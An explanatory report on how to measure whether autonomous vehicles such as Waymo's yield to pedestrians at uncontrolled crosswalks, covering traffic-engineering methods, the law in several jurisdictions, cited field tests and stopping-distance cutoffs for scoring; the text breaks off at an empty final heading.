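# Measuring whether autonomous vehicles yield to pedestrians at uncontrolled crossings

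## The measurement problem and the two methods

An uncontrolled crossing is a place to cross a road where no traffic signal or stop sign controls approaching vehicles. Some have painted stripes, while others are unmarked and continue the line of the sidewalk across the road. The law usually gives pedestrians priority at both, on terms that vary by jurisdiction, but drivers often do not yield. Li, Klavins and colleagues (2023) filmed 18 intersections without signals in Minnesota for *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections*. The share of drivers who yielded to pedestrians ranged from zero at two intersections to about 70 percent at the one with the highest rate.

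Autonomous vehicles now encounter the same crossings. The term covers any vehicle whose automated system does all the driving within its permitted area, with or without a safety driver aboard. An observer at the kerb can see whether such a vehicle stops, and traffic engineers have observed human drivers this way for more than seventy years. They use gap-acceptance models to describe who goes first and when, and the traffic conflict technique to grade how close the two parties came to a collision. Both methods grew out of research on how drivers interact with each other.

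Several companies run or test driverless taxis in American cities, and Alphabet's Waymo is well ahead of the rest. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The best fleet count comes from a pair of safety recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles, apparently every driverless car the company has. Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 of them work in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), so a yielding rate for the whole fleet would depend heavily on those two cities. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides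 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Ride counts understate how often the cars meet pedestrians, because nearly half the miles are driven without a passenger. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in November, so for now they drive only on ordinary streets. The company reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

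### One encounter, second by second

An encounter happens when a pedestrian wants to cross and a vehicle approaches at about the same time, so that one must go first. For example, a woman reaches the kerb of a two-lane street with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour (48 km/h). A car to her left is 80 metres away and travelling at the limit, so it will reach the crossing in six seconds. This is her lag, the time left before the first vehicle arrives. At an ordinary walking pace, she needs about six seconds to cross both lanes and about three to clear the lane the car is in.

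Suppose the driver starts braking gently after one second. The six seconds become eight or nine, she sees the car slowing, and she walks. The car has yielded, meaning that it slowed or stopped so that she could cross first.

Suppose instead that the driver holds speed. The pedestrian waits as the car passes at second six and another passes at second ten. She rejects the four-second gap, which is the time between the two vehicles. The road is then clear for twelve seconds, and she crosses. No car brakes or comes near her, but she loses ten seconds. An observer can also estimate her critical gap, the shortest she would accept, but only as somewhere between six and twelve seconds.

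She might instead step off at second four, when the car is two seconds away. They will collide if neither changes speed or direction, so the encounter is a traffic conflict. The time left before that collision, called the time-to-collision, is two seconds. The driver brakes hard, and the car reaches the spot about a second after she has left it. Engineers call that interval the post-encroachment time. Because the car slowed and she crossed first, a count based only on who went first would record this encounter the same way as the gentle stop.

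The figure most people want is the yielding rate, which is the number of yields divided by the number of yielding opportunities. A yielding opportunity is an encounter in which the vehicle had a duty to yield and enough distance to do so. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour cannot stop in time if someone appears at the kerb ten metres ahead, so it would be unfair to count that as a failure to yield. The rate means little without a comparison. In Minnesota, a car that yielded 50 percent of the time would have been a poor performer at one intersection and a very good one at another. The rate should therefore be compared with a human baseline, the yielding rate of human drivers at the same crossings under the same conditions.

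### Why crash records cannot settle it

When a driver doesn't slow down and the pedestrian waits, there is no crash to report. A fleet that never yielded could therefore have a clean crash record, as long as pedestrians always waited. A crossing where people have learned to distrust cars may well have fewer crashes than one where they step out confidently.

Crash counts are hard to use even for the questions they suit, for reasons given in Laureshyn and Várhelyi's (2018) manual for observers, *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*. Crashes are rare, so a reliable estimate takes a long time, during which people get hurt and the traffic usually changes. Counts also vary by chance from year to year, even at a site where nothing has changed. Many crashes are never recorded, especially those involving people outside cars.

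Yearly crash counts are noisy. *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique* (Oppe, 1977), a review for the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that crash counts at 240 intersections in one year correlated with counts at the same intersections in another year at between 0.62 and 0.69. One year's crashes therefore accounted for less than half of the variation in another's.

Waiting for crash data is a bigger problem with driverless cars, because their driving changes with each software update. Rivers reports that Waymo had dealt with the fault behind one of its two November recalls before it filed the notice. Three years of crash data on such a fleet would combine results from several software versions that drive differently.

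### Gap acceptance

Gap acceptance comes from capacity analysis, the branch of traffic engineering concerned with how many vehicles a junction can handle and how long they have to wait. *A Volume Warrant For Urban Stop Signs* (Raff, 1950) is an early and unusually clear example, and it built on studies by Greenshields, Schapiro and Ericksen. Raff wanted a numerical rule for when a side street should get a stop sign, and the rule depended on how many side-street drivers the main-street traffic would hold up. At four intersections in New Haven, observers in a car recorded arrivals and departures on a moving paper chart.

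For each side-street driver, Raff measured the lag until the next main-street car arrived, then noted whether the driver went ahead of that car (accepted the lag) or let it pass (rejected it). At Wallace and Chapel Streets, 22 of the 96 drivers who faced a lag of three to four seconds accepted it, as did 38 of the 40 who faced a lag of nine to ten seconds. Raff summarized each intersection by its critical lag, the value at which the number of accepted lags shorter than it equals the number of rejected lags longer than it. The critical lag was 4.6 seconds at Wallace and Chapel and 6.0 seconds at another intersection in the same city. Raff tentatively attributed the difference to visibility, since drivers at a blind corner have to nose out before they can see traffic and end up accepting shorter lags than they would like.

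The same method can be used with a pedestrian in place of the side-street driver, but one assumption no longer holds. Raff could treat gaps as "a property of the main-street traffic alone" because main-street drivers had priority and kept going. At a crossing, the approaching car is supposed to give way. If it slows, it lengthens the lag while the pedestrian is judging it, so the lag on the model's horizontal axis depends partly on how the car responds.

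### Conflict observation

Conflict observation began at General Motors, where Perkins and Harris (1968), in *Traffic conflict characteristics*, set out to measure the accident potential of intersections without waiting for accidents. Glennon and Thorson (1975) describe the fieldwork in *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*. Two people sat in a vehicle parked 100 to 300 feet from the intersection, one counting conflicts and the other counting traffic, in 15-minute samples through a ten-hour day. A conflict was either a traffic violation or an evasive action, which in practice meant brake lights or a forced lane change. The method was attractive because conflicts are much more frequent than accidents. Oppe reports that Perkins and Harris estimated that an intersection has as many conflicts in an hour as accidents in a year.

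Perkins and Harris's scheme had five types of conflict, none involving a pedestrian. Applying their brake-light rule unchanged at a crossing would have meant counting every courteous stop as a conflict. Oppe made a similar complaint about the rule's use on cars, arguing that much of what Perkins and Harris counted, such as precautionary braking at an intersection, was only an encounter. Oppe preferred a scale that runs from accident down through near-miss, serious conflict, conflict and encounter to mere presence. In the same year, a workshop in Oslo proposed a definition that didn't depend on brake lights. It says two road users are in conflict when they come so close in space and time that they risk colliding if their movements stay unchanged.

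The technique matured in Sweden. From the 1970s, researchers at Lund University developed a version that grades a conflict by how late a road user starts evasive action and how fast that road user is travelling at the time. Swedish researchers also applied conflict counts to pedestrians. Oppe reports that, at zebra crossings without signals, they found more conflicts with vehicles entering a street than with vehicles leaving it. The accident statistics had the same pattern, which traffic counts could not have predicted because about as many vehicles enter a street as leave it.

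The technique is based on a pyramid model, which Laureshyn and Várhelyi credit to the Swedish researcher Hydén. Ordinary encounters form the base, conflicts sit above them, and fatal accidents are the tip. If the proportions between the layers were known and steady, an analyst could calculate the number of accidents from a count of conflicts. The early evidence for that was thin. Glennon and Thorson reviewed federal data from 392 American intersections, in which the correlation between conflicts and accidents was 0.458. That explains about a fifth of the variation, and some of it may only reflect that busy intersections have more of both. This weakness matters less when the aim is to describe how late a car braked for a pedestrian, since that requires no forecast of injuries.

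### What the camera records and what the analyst infers

Surveillance-based measurement means scoring encounters from fixed or overhead video instead of from crash reports. Glennon and Thorson had earlier used "surveillance" for a day of observation from a parked vehicle. Training an observer in the Swedish technique takes a full week, and Laureshyn and Várhelyi attribute the decline of conflict studies after the early 1990s to the cost of human observers. Automated video analysis has since revived these studies. It also makes longer observation practical, which helps because safer roads produce fewer conflicts per hour. The manual cites an older judgment that 30 hours at a site was enough and a newer one that 75 to 80 hours is barely enough.

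Camera studies vary a good deal in how much they automate. Li and colleagues put cameras on poles up to 30 feet high and recorded for one to two weeks at each intersection, and one trained person then picked out more than 3,300 interactions by hand. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) describes two cameras at each site, 6 to 10 metres up, and software that flags a conflict where predicted paths overlap. Where pedestrians are scarce, or too varied to compare, researchers can use a staged crossing, in which a trained person approaches the same way each time so that every vehicle meets the same pedestrian.

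Both methods use positions and times taken from video. An analyst using gap acceptance observes when the pedestrian arrived, how long the lag was and who went first, then infers the critical gap from many such cases because it can't be observed directly. It is harder to infer why a pedestrian went first, since the car may have made room or may have been too far away to need to. An analyst using the conflict technique observes speeds, paths and braking, then infers a collision that didn't happen by projecting both parties forward as if neither had reacted.

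Neither method gives a yielding rate by itself. A car that drives past a waiting pedestrian fails to yield but produces no conflict, while a car that brakes late yields and still produces one. *Multi-view Phase-aware Pedestrian-Vehicle Incident Reasoning Framework with Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites work which found that conflict indicators have to be read differently in yielding and non-yielding encounters. For example, a post-encroachment time of one second is alarming if the car never slowed, but much less so if it stopped and then crept forward behind the pedestrian.

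San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, deals with this by counting driver yields and close calls separately. In its guidance, it asks for yields as a percentage of all interactions between pedestrians and vehicles, and for each close call to be labelled by which party gave way. A summary table in the guidance lists 603 interactions, with three in which the pedestrian gave way and six close calls. So at least three of the close calls involved a driver who yielded.

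## Deciding what counts as a yield and as a chance to yield

Before anyone films a crossing, the analyst has to define when a driver's duty to yield begins and what the driver must do to fulfill it. The first definition determines which encounters go in the denominator of the yielding rate. Traffic law can inform both definitions, but legislators wrote it for police officers and juries, who can judge each case on its facts, whereas two people scoring the same 3,000 video clips need a rule that gives them the same answer.

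### When the duty begins

Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield the right-of-way to a pedestrian "crossing the roadway" in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection. Someone waiting on the kerb isn't crossing the roadway yet, so on a plain reading the duty to yield starts when they step onto the road. Pedestrians may not suddenly walk or run into the path of a vehicle so close that it is an immediate hazard, or unnecessarily stop or delay traffic in the crosswalk. A driver still owes due care to a pedestrian who breaks these rules.

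Oregon's rule is stricter and more exact. Section 811.028 of *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 811* (2025) requires a driver to "stop and remain stopped" while a pedestrian in a crosswalk is in the driver's lane or the lane next to it. A pedestrian is crossing as soon as any part of her body, wheelchair, cane, crutch or bicycle moves onto the roadway with the intent to proceed. If she sets out across four lanes, a driver in the fourth has no duty to stop until she enters the third. For a blind pedestrian with a white cane or a guide dog, the duty begins while she is still at the kerb, because a separate section covers someone who is "about to cross".

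At British zebra crossings, which are striped and have no signals, a pedestrian on the carriageway has legal precedence over any vehicle that has not yet entered the crossing, under *Schedule 14 Signs for traffic control by light signals, signs for crossings*. Official advice in *Pedestrian, cycle and equestrian crossings* is that drivers "should" give way to people waiting and "must" give way to people who have moved onto the crossing, so a driver who passes someone waiting at the kerb has ignored advice without breaking the law. Hong Kong has the same threshold, and the Hong Kong Transport Department tells pedestrians in *Using Zebra Crossings* to take a small step onto the crossing if necessary, which meets the threshold and shows drivers that they wish to cross.

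In Germany and Austria, the duty to yield begins earlier. The German regulation, printed in Verkehrsplanungsamt Nürnberg's leaflet *Merkblatt zur Benutzung von Zebrastreifen* (2008), requires drivers to let people cross who recognizably want to use a zebra crossing, and to approach only at moderate speed. Austria has a similar rule, which a tribunal in Upper Austria, UVS Oberösterreich, interpreted in *VwSen-104062/8/Br* (1996). Two schoolchildren were already standing at a crossing when a driver was 40 metres away, and the driver did not slow down. The tribunal accepted that drivers need not stop for everyone who happens to be near a crossing. But it held that this driver had to slow down before judging whether the children really meant to cross, which would have been possible at 20 km/h.

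UVS Oberösterreich also held that a pedestrian keeps her protection if she stays on the kerb because a car keeps coming at the same speed. On video, she may look afterwards like someone who never wanted to cross, but treating her as uninterested would reward the driver for frightening her off. A scorer can respect the ruling by first deciding whether she was trying to cross, using only the footage up to the point where the car should have responded, and then watching what the car did.

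The point at which a chance to yield begins can change the result of a single encounter. In the earlier example, a woman reaches the kerb when a car travelling at 30 miles an hour is 80 metres away, and she steps off four seconds later. In Austria the driver's duty begins when she reaches the kerb, which leaves ample room to stop. In California it begins when she steps onto the road, and by then the car is 27 metres away. Recording both moments for every encounter is worthwhile because the same footage can then give a yield rate for each starting point. The rate from the kerb is closer to what pedestrians care about, but only the rate from the first step supports a statement about compliance with California law.

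### What the driver has to do

The Judicial Council of California, in *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023), tells juries that a driver who must yield the right-of-way has to let the other party go first. This definition does not require the driver to stop, and the state's courts have said so since the 1930s.

The main case is *People v. McLachlan* (1939). A man was driving up Figueroa Street after dark at about 25 miles an hour when two pedestrians crossed in front of him and cleared his lane. A second car then came up fast in the next lane, and they leapt back into his path when he was 20 feet away. He braked and swerved but hit them. The court reversed his conviction for failing to yield. It reasoned that right-of-way is at issue only when two parties would be in danger of colliding if both carried on without delay. A driver must stop whenever yielding requires it, but the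 court held that he isn't required to do the impossible. Once he has let a pedestrian pass "undisturbed and unhurried" and get safely clear, he may go, even if she is still in the crosswalk.

A driver can miss a pedestrian and still fail to yield, however, as *People v. Hahn* (1950) shows. The case arose at a traffic signal, but it concerned the same duty to "yield the right of way". When the light turned green, a pedestrian was still about 20 feet from the driver's lane, and the driver went. The court called it a close decision and upheld the conviction. It held that a pedestrian is entitled to more than the space her body takes up, and must be able to cross without a threat that would reasonably make her step back or hesitate.

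This is useful to an analyst because stepping back and hesitating are visible on video. Scorers will usually agree on whether a pedestrian broke stride before clearing the car's lane, but they will disagree on whether her rights were respected.

### San Francisco's field definitions

SFMTA's procedure for observing drivers, last updated in July 2017, defines the duty to yield in terms an observer can count. A pedestrian counts as attempting to cross when she is within five feet of the edge of the street, is stopped or walking toward the crossing, and is looking for a gap in traffic. Someone who stands on the kerb ramp with no clear intention of crossing doesn't count. A driver yields by stopping before the crosswalk and waiting until the pedestrian has cleared the lanes on the driver's side of the street.

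Both definitions go beyond the statute. The agency includes kerb ramps because it expects drivers to yield to people waiting there, while section 21950 protects people who are already crossing. The agency also requires a full stop and a longer wait than *People v. McLachlan* does. San Francisco can therefore record a driver who obeyed California law as failing to yield. This is acceptable in a study of how comfortable a street is to cross, but the resulting figure isn't a count of legal violations.

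The procedure treats lines of cars, or platoons, unevenly. If the first driver in a platoon fails to yield, the observer records a failure for that car and for each following car that doesn't yield. If the first driver yields, the whole platoon counts as one yield. Suppose two pedestrians each meet a platoon of four cars, and one platoon stops while the other drives through. Half the platoons yielded, but the observer records one yield and four failures, a rate of 20 percent. The rule reflects a pedestrian's wait quite well, since each passing car prolongs it. For judging a particular fleet, it is better to score each autonomous vehicle separately and note its place in the line. Stopping behind a stopped car is not evidence of how a vehicle treats pedestrians, so a vehicle that does this should get no score.

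At crosswalks between intersections, SFMTA also asks for a line on the site map beyond which a driver can see an arriving pedestrian and still stop. Observers stand where drivers won't mistake them for people waiting to cross. The agency permits mock crossings at sites where few people cross.

### Hard cases

A car may slow to walking pace and roll through behind the pedestrian without stopping. Oregon treats this as a violation if she is still in the car's lane or the next one, while California allows it if she never had to hesitate. California's approach suits a general yielding rate better, because software can time a slow approach closely without disadvantaging the pedestrian. The encounter should count as a yield if she enters and clears the car's lane before the car does, without stopping, stepping back or breaking into a run. Scorers should still mark which yields were full stops,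 so that readers can recalculate the rate under Oregon's rule.

A car that brakes only after the pedestrian has stepped out is harder to classify. It has complied with the law if we measure from her first step, but if we measure from when she was waiting at the kerb, it ignored her until she forced it to stop. Counting late stops the same as earlier ones would give a fleet that stops only for bold pedestrians the same score as one that stops for everybody. A fair treatment is to call the late stop a forced yield, which counts as a yield in the rate from the first step, but only as a chance to yield in the rate from the kerb. A yield is forced if the car began to slow only after the pedestrian's foot touched the road.

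When a car stops for a pedestrian, it can dangerously hide her from a driver coming up in the next lane. Oregon therefore forbids drivers to overtake a vehicle that has stopped at a crosswalk to let someone cross. British law bars drivers from passing the leading vehicle on the approach to a crossing, and German law prohibits overtaking at crossings altogether. A scorer should likewise record a failure when an autonomous vehicle passes a car stopped for a pedestrian, even if its sensors could not detect her, because the stopped car is sufficient warning. British law also treats the two halves of a zebra crossing with a central refuge as separate crossings, and a scorer can do the same by starting a new encounter at the refuge.

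Pedestrians sometimes wave the car on. In *People v. Noland* (1948), a driver turning left testified that he and the pedestrian had both stopped, the pedestrian about a foot from the kerb, and that the pedestrian had motioned him through. The prosecution's evidence was that the pedestrian was 20 feet into the street and that the car missed him by about a foot. The appeal court ordered a new trial because the jury should have known that a pedestrian can waive the right-of-way. The court said that waving a driver on from a safe place can show a waiver, but hesitating, stopping or jumping back out of uncertainty cannot.

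Civil cases set a lower bar for finding that a pedestrian gave up the right of way. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 702. Waiver of Right-of-Way* (2020) lets a driver go first on a reasonable belief that the pedestrian has given way, and it cites a 1963 ruling that the pedestrian need not have consciously intended to. *People v. Noland* is the safer guide for scoring, because a looser test would count nervous pauses as permission. If the car had already slowed or stopped when the pedestrian waved it on, it should be scored as having yielded, because she had the chance to cross. If she waved while the car was still approaching at full speed, the encounter should be left out, because she may have been courteous or may have assumed the car would not stop.

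### Geoffrey Fowler's crosswalk

The best-known attempt to score Waymo's cars this way is a column by Geoffrey Fowler, published in *The Washington Post* on 30 December 2024. The site was a marked crosswalk on Fowler's street in San Francisco, which Fowler crosses to get to work and to the park with the children. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* reports that the street has a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and a small median halfway across, and that many human drivers in the video didn't stop either.

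Fowler would take one step from the kerb onto the striped pavement, stop, look at the approaching Waymo and wait. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes the video's result that the car stopped about three times in ten over more than 20 crossings. Cars also passed while Fowler was stuck on the median. In one week Fowler documented more than a dozen cars that failed to yield. The cars stopped only some of the time in both heavy and light traffic, when Fowler crossed with a second person, and when Fowler stuck out one foot. They did stop when Fowler darted into the street.

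Waymo replied that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, to judge whether a person is about to cross or just milling around, and that they also consider the speed and proximity of other vehicles. The company added that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. It did not admit breaking any law, but it acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians. Fowler called it hubris to let a prediction about pedestrians override a law that protects them. Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, also thought the cars should stop. He suggested that they stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road in a marked crosswalk, which might encourage other drivers to do the same.

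Under most of the definitions above, the car should have yielded to Fowler. One step onto the stripes meets SFMTA's test for an attempt to cross, and it is almost exactly what Hong Kong's transport department recommends. Waymo's test of intent also appears in Oregon's statute, but forward motion is weak evidence of intent. A cautious person stops moving because she doubts that the car will stop, and *People v. Noland* held that such a pause does not give up the right of way. Waymo has a better argument in California's rule against stopping in a crosswalk unnecessarily, but that rule does not cover a person who stops to avoid being run over.

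Fowler claimed too much in arguing, as Slashdot reports it, that cars in California must always stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The courts require a stop only when a car cannot yield without one. Fowler's test also covered only one site, with so few crossings that the margin of error is wide. The published figure doesn't include how far away each car was when Fowler stepped out, so some of the cars may have been too close to stop. The test also doesn't describe today's fleet. A year later, Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the cars were driving more assertively in general and behaving more impatiently toward pedestrians.

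### Law or prevailing norm

The dispute over one crosswalk stems from a disagreement about whether an autonomous vehicle should do what the law requires or what the drivers around it do.

There is a reasonable safety argument for following the norm, because a car that stops where nobody expects it to can get hit from behind. Waymo (2016) described a test car that detected a pedestrian entering a crosswalk, began to brake, and was hit from behind by another vehicle. The company's point about adjacent cars is stronger. On a road with two lanes each way, a car that stops alone may draw a pedestrian out in front of a driver who can't see her. *Using the road (159 to 203)*, part of Britain's Highway Code, similarly tells drivers not to wave pedestrians across because another vehicle may be approaching, but the code still tells them to give way. The danger is a reason for a car to stop carefully,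 perhaps earlier and further back so that the pedestrian can see past it.

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* makes a different argument, about traffic as a whole. It predicts that if robotaxis always yield, people will learn to walk out in front of them, cyclists will stop checking before they merge, and city streets will become gridlocked. This may be right about people who cross mid-block, but it is a weak argument at a crosswalk, where the law already gives pedestrians priority and they are meant to use it.

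The norm is also a poor standard because it varies so much. A car that matched its neighbours would never yield at the two Minnesota intersections where Li and colleagues saw no driver yield, and those are the places where pedestrians most need drivers to stop. Waymo's cars already depart from the norm by keeping to speed limits that human drivers routinely exceed, as Streetsblog California's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025) points out. If the company accepts driving more slowly than other traffic to obey the law, it can't easily cite local custom as a reason not to yield at crosswalks.

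Koopman's hope that one stopping car will encourage others to stop has some indirect support. SFMTA's field manual warns observers that when the first driver in a platoon fails to yield, the drivers behind tend not to yield either. This remark doesn't prove that a stop in one lane encourages drivers in other lanes to stop, but it does suggest that the leading car's behaviour can influence other drivers.

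The law should define what counts as a yield, and how drivers usually behave should enter only through the human baseline. If the scoring rule excused an autonomous vehicle whenever the cars beside it kept going, it would include the same behavior the baseline is meant to measure, and a fleet could score 100 percent on a street where nobody ever stopped. The scorer should record what the adjacent cars did, so that readers can see whether failures cluster where being the only car to stop would have been risky.

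### The ticket in San Francisco

Police and an autonomous-vehicle company have publicly disagreed about whether a car yielded. In March 2018, a San Francisco motorcycle officer pulled over a test car belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, and ticketed the person inside for failing to yield to a woman in a crosswalk. A police spokeswoman said the car "cut the pedestrian off", according to Fox News' *Self-driving car passenger slapped with ticket in San Francisco, police say*.

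CBS News' *Self-Driving Car Ticketed; Company Disputes Violation* reports that, according to Cruise's data, the pedestrian was 10.8 feet (3.3 metres) from the car when it set off in self-driving mode along Harrison Street at 14th. Cruise's statement described the duty as letting pedestrians proceed "undisturbed and unhurried", a phrase from *People v. McLachlan*, and maintained that the car had done so. The Internet Patrol quotes the police as replying that they don't work with such data and go by what the officer saw.

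Whether the driver had to yield depends on which way the woman was walking, so even a precise distance can't settle it alone. If she had already passed in front of the car and was 10.8 feet beyond its path, the driver was free to go. If she was still walking toward the path, she would have reached it in under three seconds at an ordinary pace, and the driver in *People v. Hahn* lost the case even though the pedestrian was nearly twice as far away. The police account suggests that the woman was still approaching. To score the encounter from a log, an analyst would need to know her direction and speed, and whether she slowed or stepped back when the car moved.

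### Leaving out cars that could not stop

Both the law and the yielding rate make allowance for a car with no room to stop. *People v. McLachlan* excuses a driver who is already too close, and a pedestrian must not step in front of a vehicle that is an immediate hazard. A 1969 ruling quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 710. Duties of Care for Pedestrians and Drivers in Crosswalk* (2025) limits the rule about pedestrians to vehicles so close that a crash is virtually impossible to avoid. A scorer needs a numerical cutoff instead, which comes from the distance a car takes to stop.

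Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* when the pedestrian attempts to cross. For the reaction time *t* nothing happens and the car covers *v·t*. It then brakes at a steady rate *a*, which takes *v/a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. The total is

*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A driver faces much the same choice when a light turns amber as when a pedestrian arrives at the kerb, and traffic engineers use the same reasoning to time amber signals. An amber must last long enough for a driver who is too close to stop to reach the intersection before the red. That driver is less than *d* away and travelling at speed *v*, so the amber must last *d/v*, which is *t* + *v*/(2*a*). The usual American values are a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 3.05 m/s² (10 feet per second squared), a firm but comfortable rate. At 30 miles an hour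 they give an amber of 3.2 seconds. A dilemma zone is a stretch of road where a driver can neither stop nor get through in time. Bryant (2013), in *Study of Truck Driver Behavior at the Onset of a Yellow Traffic Signal*, notes that engineers calculate amber times to protect passenger cars from it.

A car 40 metres from the crossing, travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.41 m/s), needs 29.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 3.05 m/s². With a reaction time of 1 second, it travels another 13.4 metres before braking, so it needs 42.9 metres in total and, under the rule, not stopping doesn't count as a failure to yield. With an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it needs 33.5 metres, so not stopping does count. The table gives the stopping distance under several sets of assumptions.

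| Assumptions, at 30 miles an hour | Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed | Car 40 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber-signal values | 1.0 s | 3.05 m/s² | 42.9 m | Left out |
| Amber-signal values, poor road | 1.15 s | 2.81 m/s² | 47.5 m | Left out |
| Amber-signal braking, faster reaction | 0.3 s | 3.05 m/s² | 33.5 m | Counted |
| Harder braking, friction of 0.5 | 1.0 s | 4.9 m/s² | 31.7 m | Counted |
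| Sight-distance values for road design | 2.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 60.0 m | Left out |

The row for a poor road uses adjustments from research described in Claims Journal's *Length of Yellow Traffic Lights Could Prevent Accidents* (2012), which found that drivers on such roads react 15 percent more slowly and brake 8 percent less hard. The friction value comes from a University of Idaho teaching exercise on amber timing. The last row uses the standard values from the Green Book, the American road design manual to which SFMTA refers its observers for the line on the site map. These values are deliberately cautious so that even a slow driver can stop, and in a scoring rule that caution favours the driver.

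The amber-signal values are generous too. The research in Claims Journal found that drivers take slightly over a second to react but brake significantly harder than signal designers assume. ITS International describes a study of real signals by Chang, Messer and Santiago, in which 85 percent of drivers stopped if they were three or more seconds away when the light turned amber, and almost all carried on if they were two seconds away or less. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 40 metres in three seconds. So the rule excuses a car at a distance where most people would have managed to stop, which is a reasonable trade-off because it leaves no doubt about the failures that remain.

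The exclusion has to cover yields as well as failures to yield. The woman who stepped off when the car was 27 metres away was able to cross because the driver braked hard. If the chance to yield is counted from her first step, that encounter falls outside the denominator. Counting it as a yield while dropping similar encounters in which the driver kept going would inflate the rate.

A scoring rule should calculate stopping distance from the car's actual speed or the speed limit, whichever is lower. At 35 miles an hour a car needs 55.8 metres to stop, so without this cap a driver doing 35 in a 30 zone would be excused for not yielding at 50 metres because they were speeding. The court in *People v. McLachlan* treated failing to yield and speeding as separate offences and thought a speeding charge might have succeeded, but a scoring rule for yielding has no separate penalty for speeding. Without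 the cap, human drivers would also be excused more often than Waymo's cars because they drive faster.

The rule also needs an outer limit on how far away a car can be and still count as having a chance to yield. Read literally, the legal test imposes a duty only if the car and the pedestrian would collide if both carried on. The woman at the kerb needs about three seconds to clear the near lane, so a car in that lane more than three seconds away would have no duty to yield. But a car that needs 42.9 metres to stop is excused if it is less than 3.2 seconds away, so the two tests together would leave no yielding opportunities in the near lane. The margin in *People v. Hahn* avoids this because it entitles her to cross without being made to hesitate, so a car can have a duty to yield even if it would miss her. A simple outer limit is the time she needs to cross the whole road, about six seconds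 or 80 metres.

### Which reaction time to use

A reaction time of 1 second is a fair convention for a human driver. For an autonomous vehicle the choice is open, and it matters most at distances between 33.5 and 42.9 metres. At 40 metres, the car has a chance to yield only if it can react in less than 0.78 seconds.

The argument for holding the car to its own ability is that the law excuses drivers who cannot stop, and a car that can begin braking in 0.3 seconds can stop from 40 metres. It would be odd to excuse that car because a human would have reacted too slowly, especially when quick reactions are part of the case for putting such cars on the road.

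The 0.3-second reaction time is an assumption, and the true figure is hard to determine. A car's reaction time includes detecting the pedestrian, concluding that she wants to cross and applying the brakes, and the middle step may take much longer when she is standing still than when she is striding toward the road. Letting each company supply its own reaction time would also reward slower systems, because more of their encounters would be excluded and they would have fewer chances to fail. A company that chose gentle braking for its passengers' comfort would benefit in the same way.

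Using a reaction time of 1 second for everyone avoids both problems and applies the same test to the fleet and the human baseline, but it is lenient on the autonomous vehicle. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random moments and the scorer counts cars up to 80 metres away. Shortening the reaction time to 0.3 seconds then makes the denominator about a quarter larger, and in all the added encounters the car is closer than 42.9 metres. A fleet that yielded 80 percent of the time beyond that distance but only 40 percent of the time in the added encounters would drop to about 72 percent overall.

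The comparison with human drivers should therefore use 1 second for both. The fleet's rate at 0.3 seconds should appear beside it as a stricter figure. Every company should use the same 0.3 seconds until someone outside the companies has measured a better value.

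## Collecting encounters by video, staged crossings and vehicle logs

To apply the scoring rule, an analyst has to know when the pedestrian reached the kerb, when she stepped into the road, the car's distance and speed at each moment, and when it began to slow. A camera beside or above the crossing can record all of this for any pedestrian who comes along. In a staged crossing, the pedestrian acts the same way each time, so that only the car's response varies. The car's own log records its speed and braking most precisely, but it belongs to the company under assessment.

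### Placing the camera

The camera has to cover both kerbs and as much of the approach as the rule requires, about 80 metres at 30 miles an hour. Trees and property lines often make this difficult. Shaon, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration of Pedestrian Assertiveness and Its Association with Driver Yielding Behavior*, filmed one uncontrolled crossing in Milwaukee and one in Madison, Wisconsin. A tree hid one side of the Milwaukee intersection, and the camera angle allowed only rough estimates of speed. Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, chose sites in Austin, Texas, near university property, where they could leave equipment safely, but vegetation still hid one crosswalk.

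Filming from a drone avoids most obstacles. *Assessment of cyclists yielding to pedestrians at an unsignalized zebra crossing* (Nassereddine, 2025) uses public drone recordings from Germany to study whether cyclists give way. The drone filmed an 80 by 40 metre area of street from more than 60 metres up. The frames are 4,096 pixels wide, so each pixel spans about two centimetres of road. Nassereddine notes that people change their behaviour when they notice a camera, and that a drone at this height is effectively invisible to them. Faces also can't be identified from above, which matters under German privacy law.

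Drone recordings are short and have a narrow view. Each one lasted about 20 minutes, and the recordings of this intersection total about four hours. With the crossing in the middle of the frame, an 80-metre view includes only 40 metres of road on each side. A car at 30 miles an hour needs 42.9 metres to stop under the scoring rule, so every yielding opportunity at that speed would begin outside the frame. A drone doesn't always solve the problem of hidden vehicles either. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) reports difficulty tracking vehicles that were bunched together.

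### From pixels to encounters

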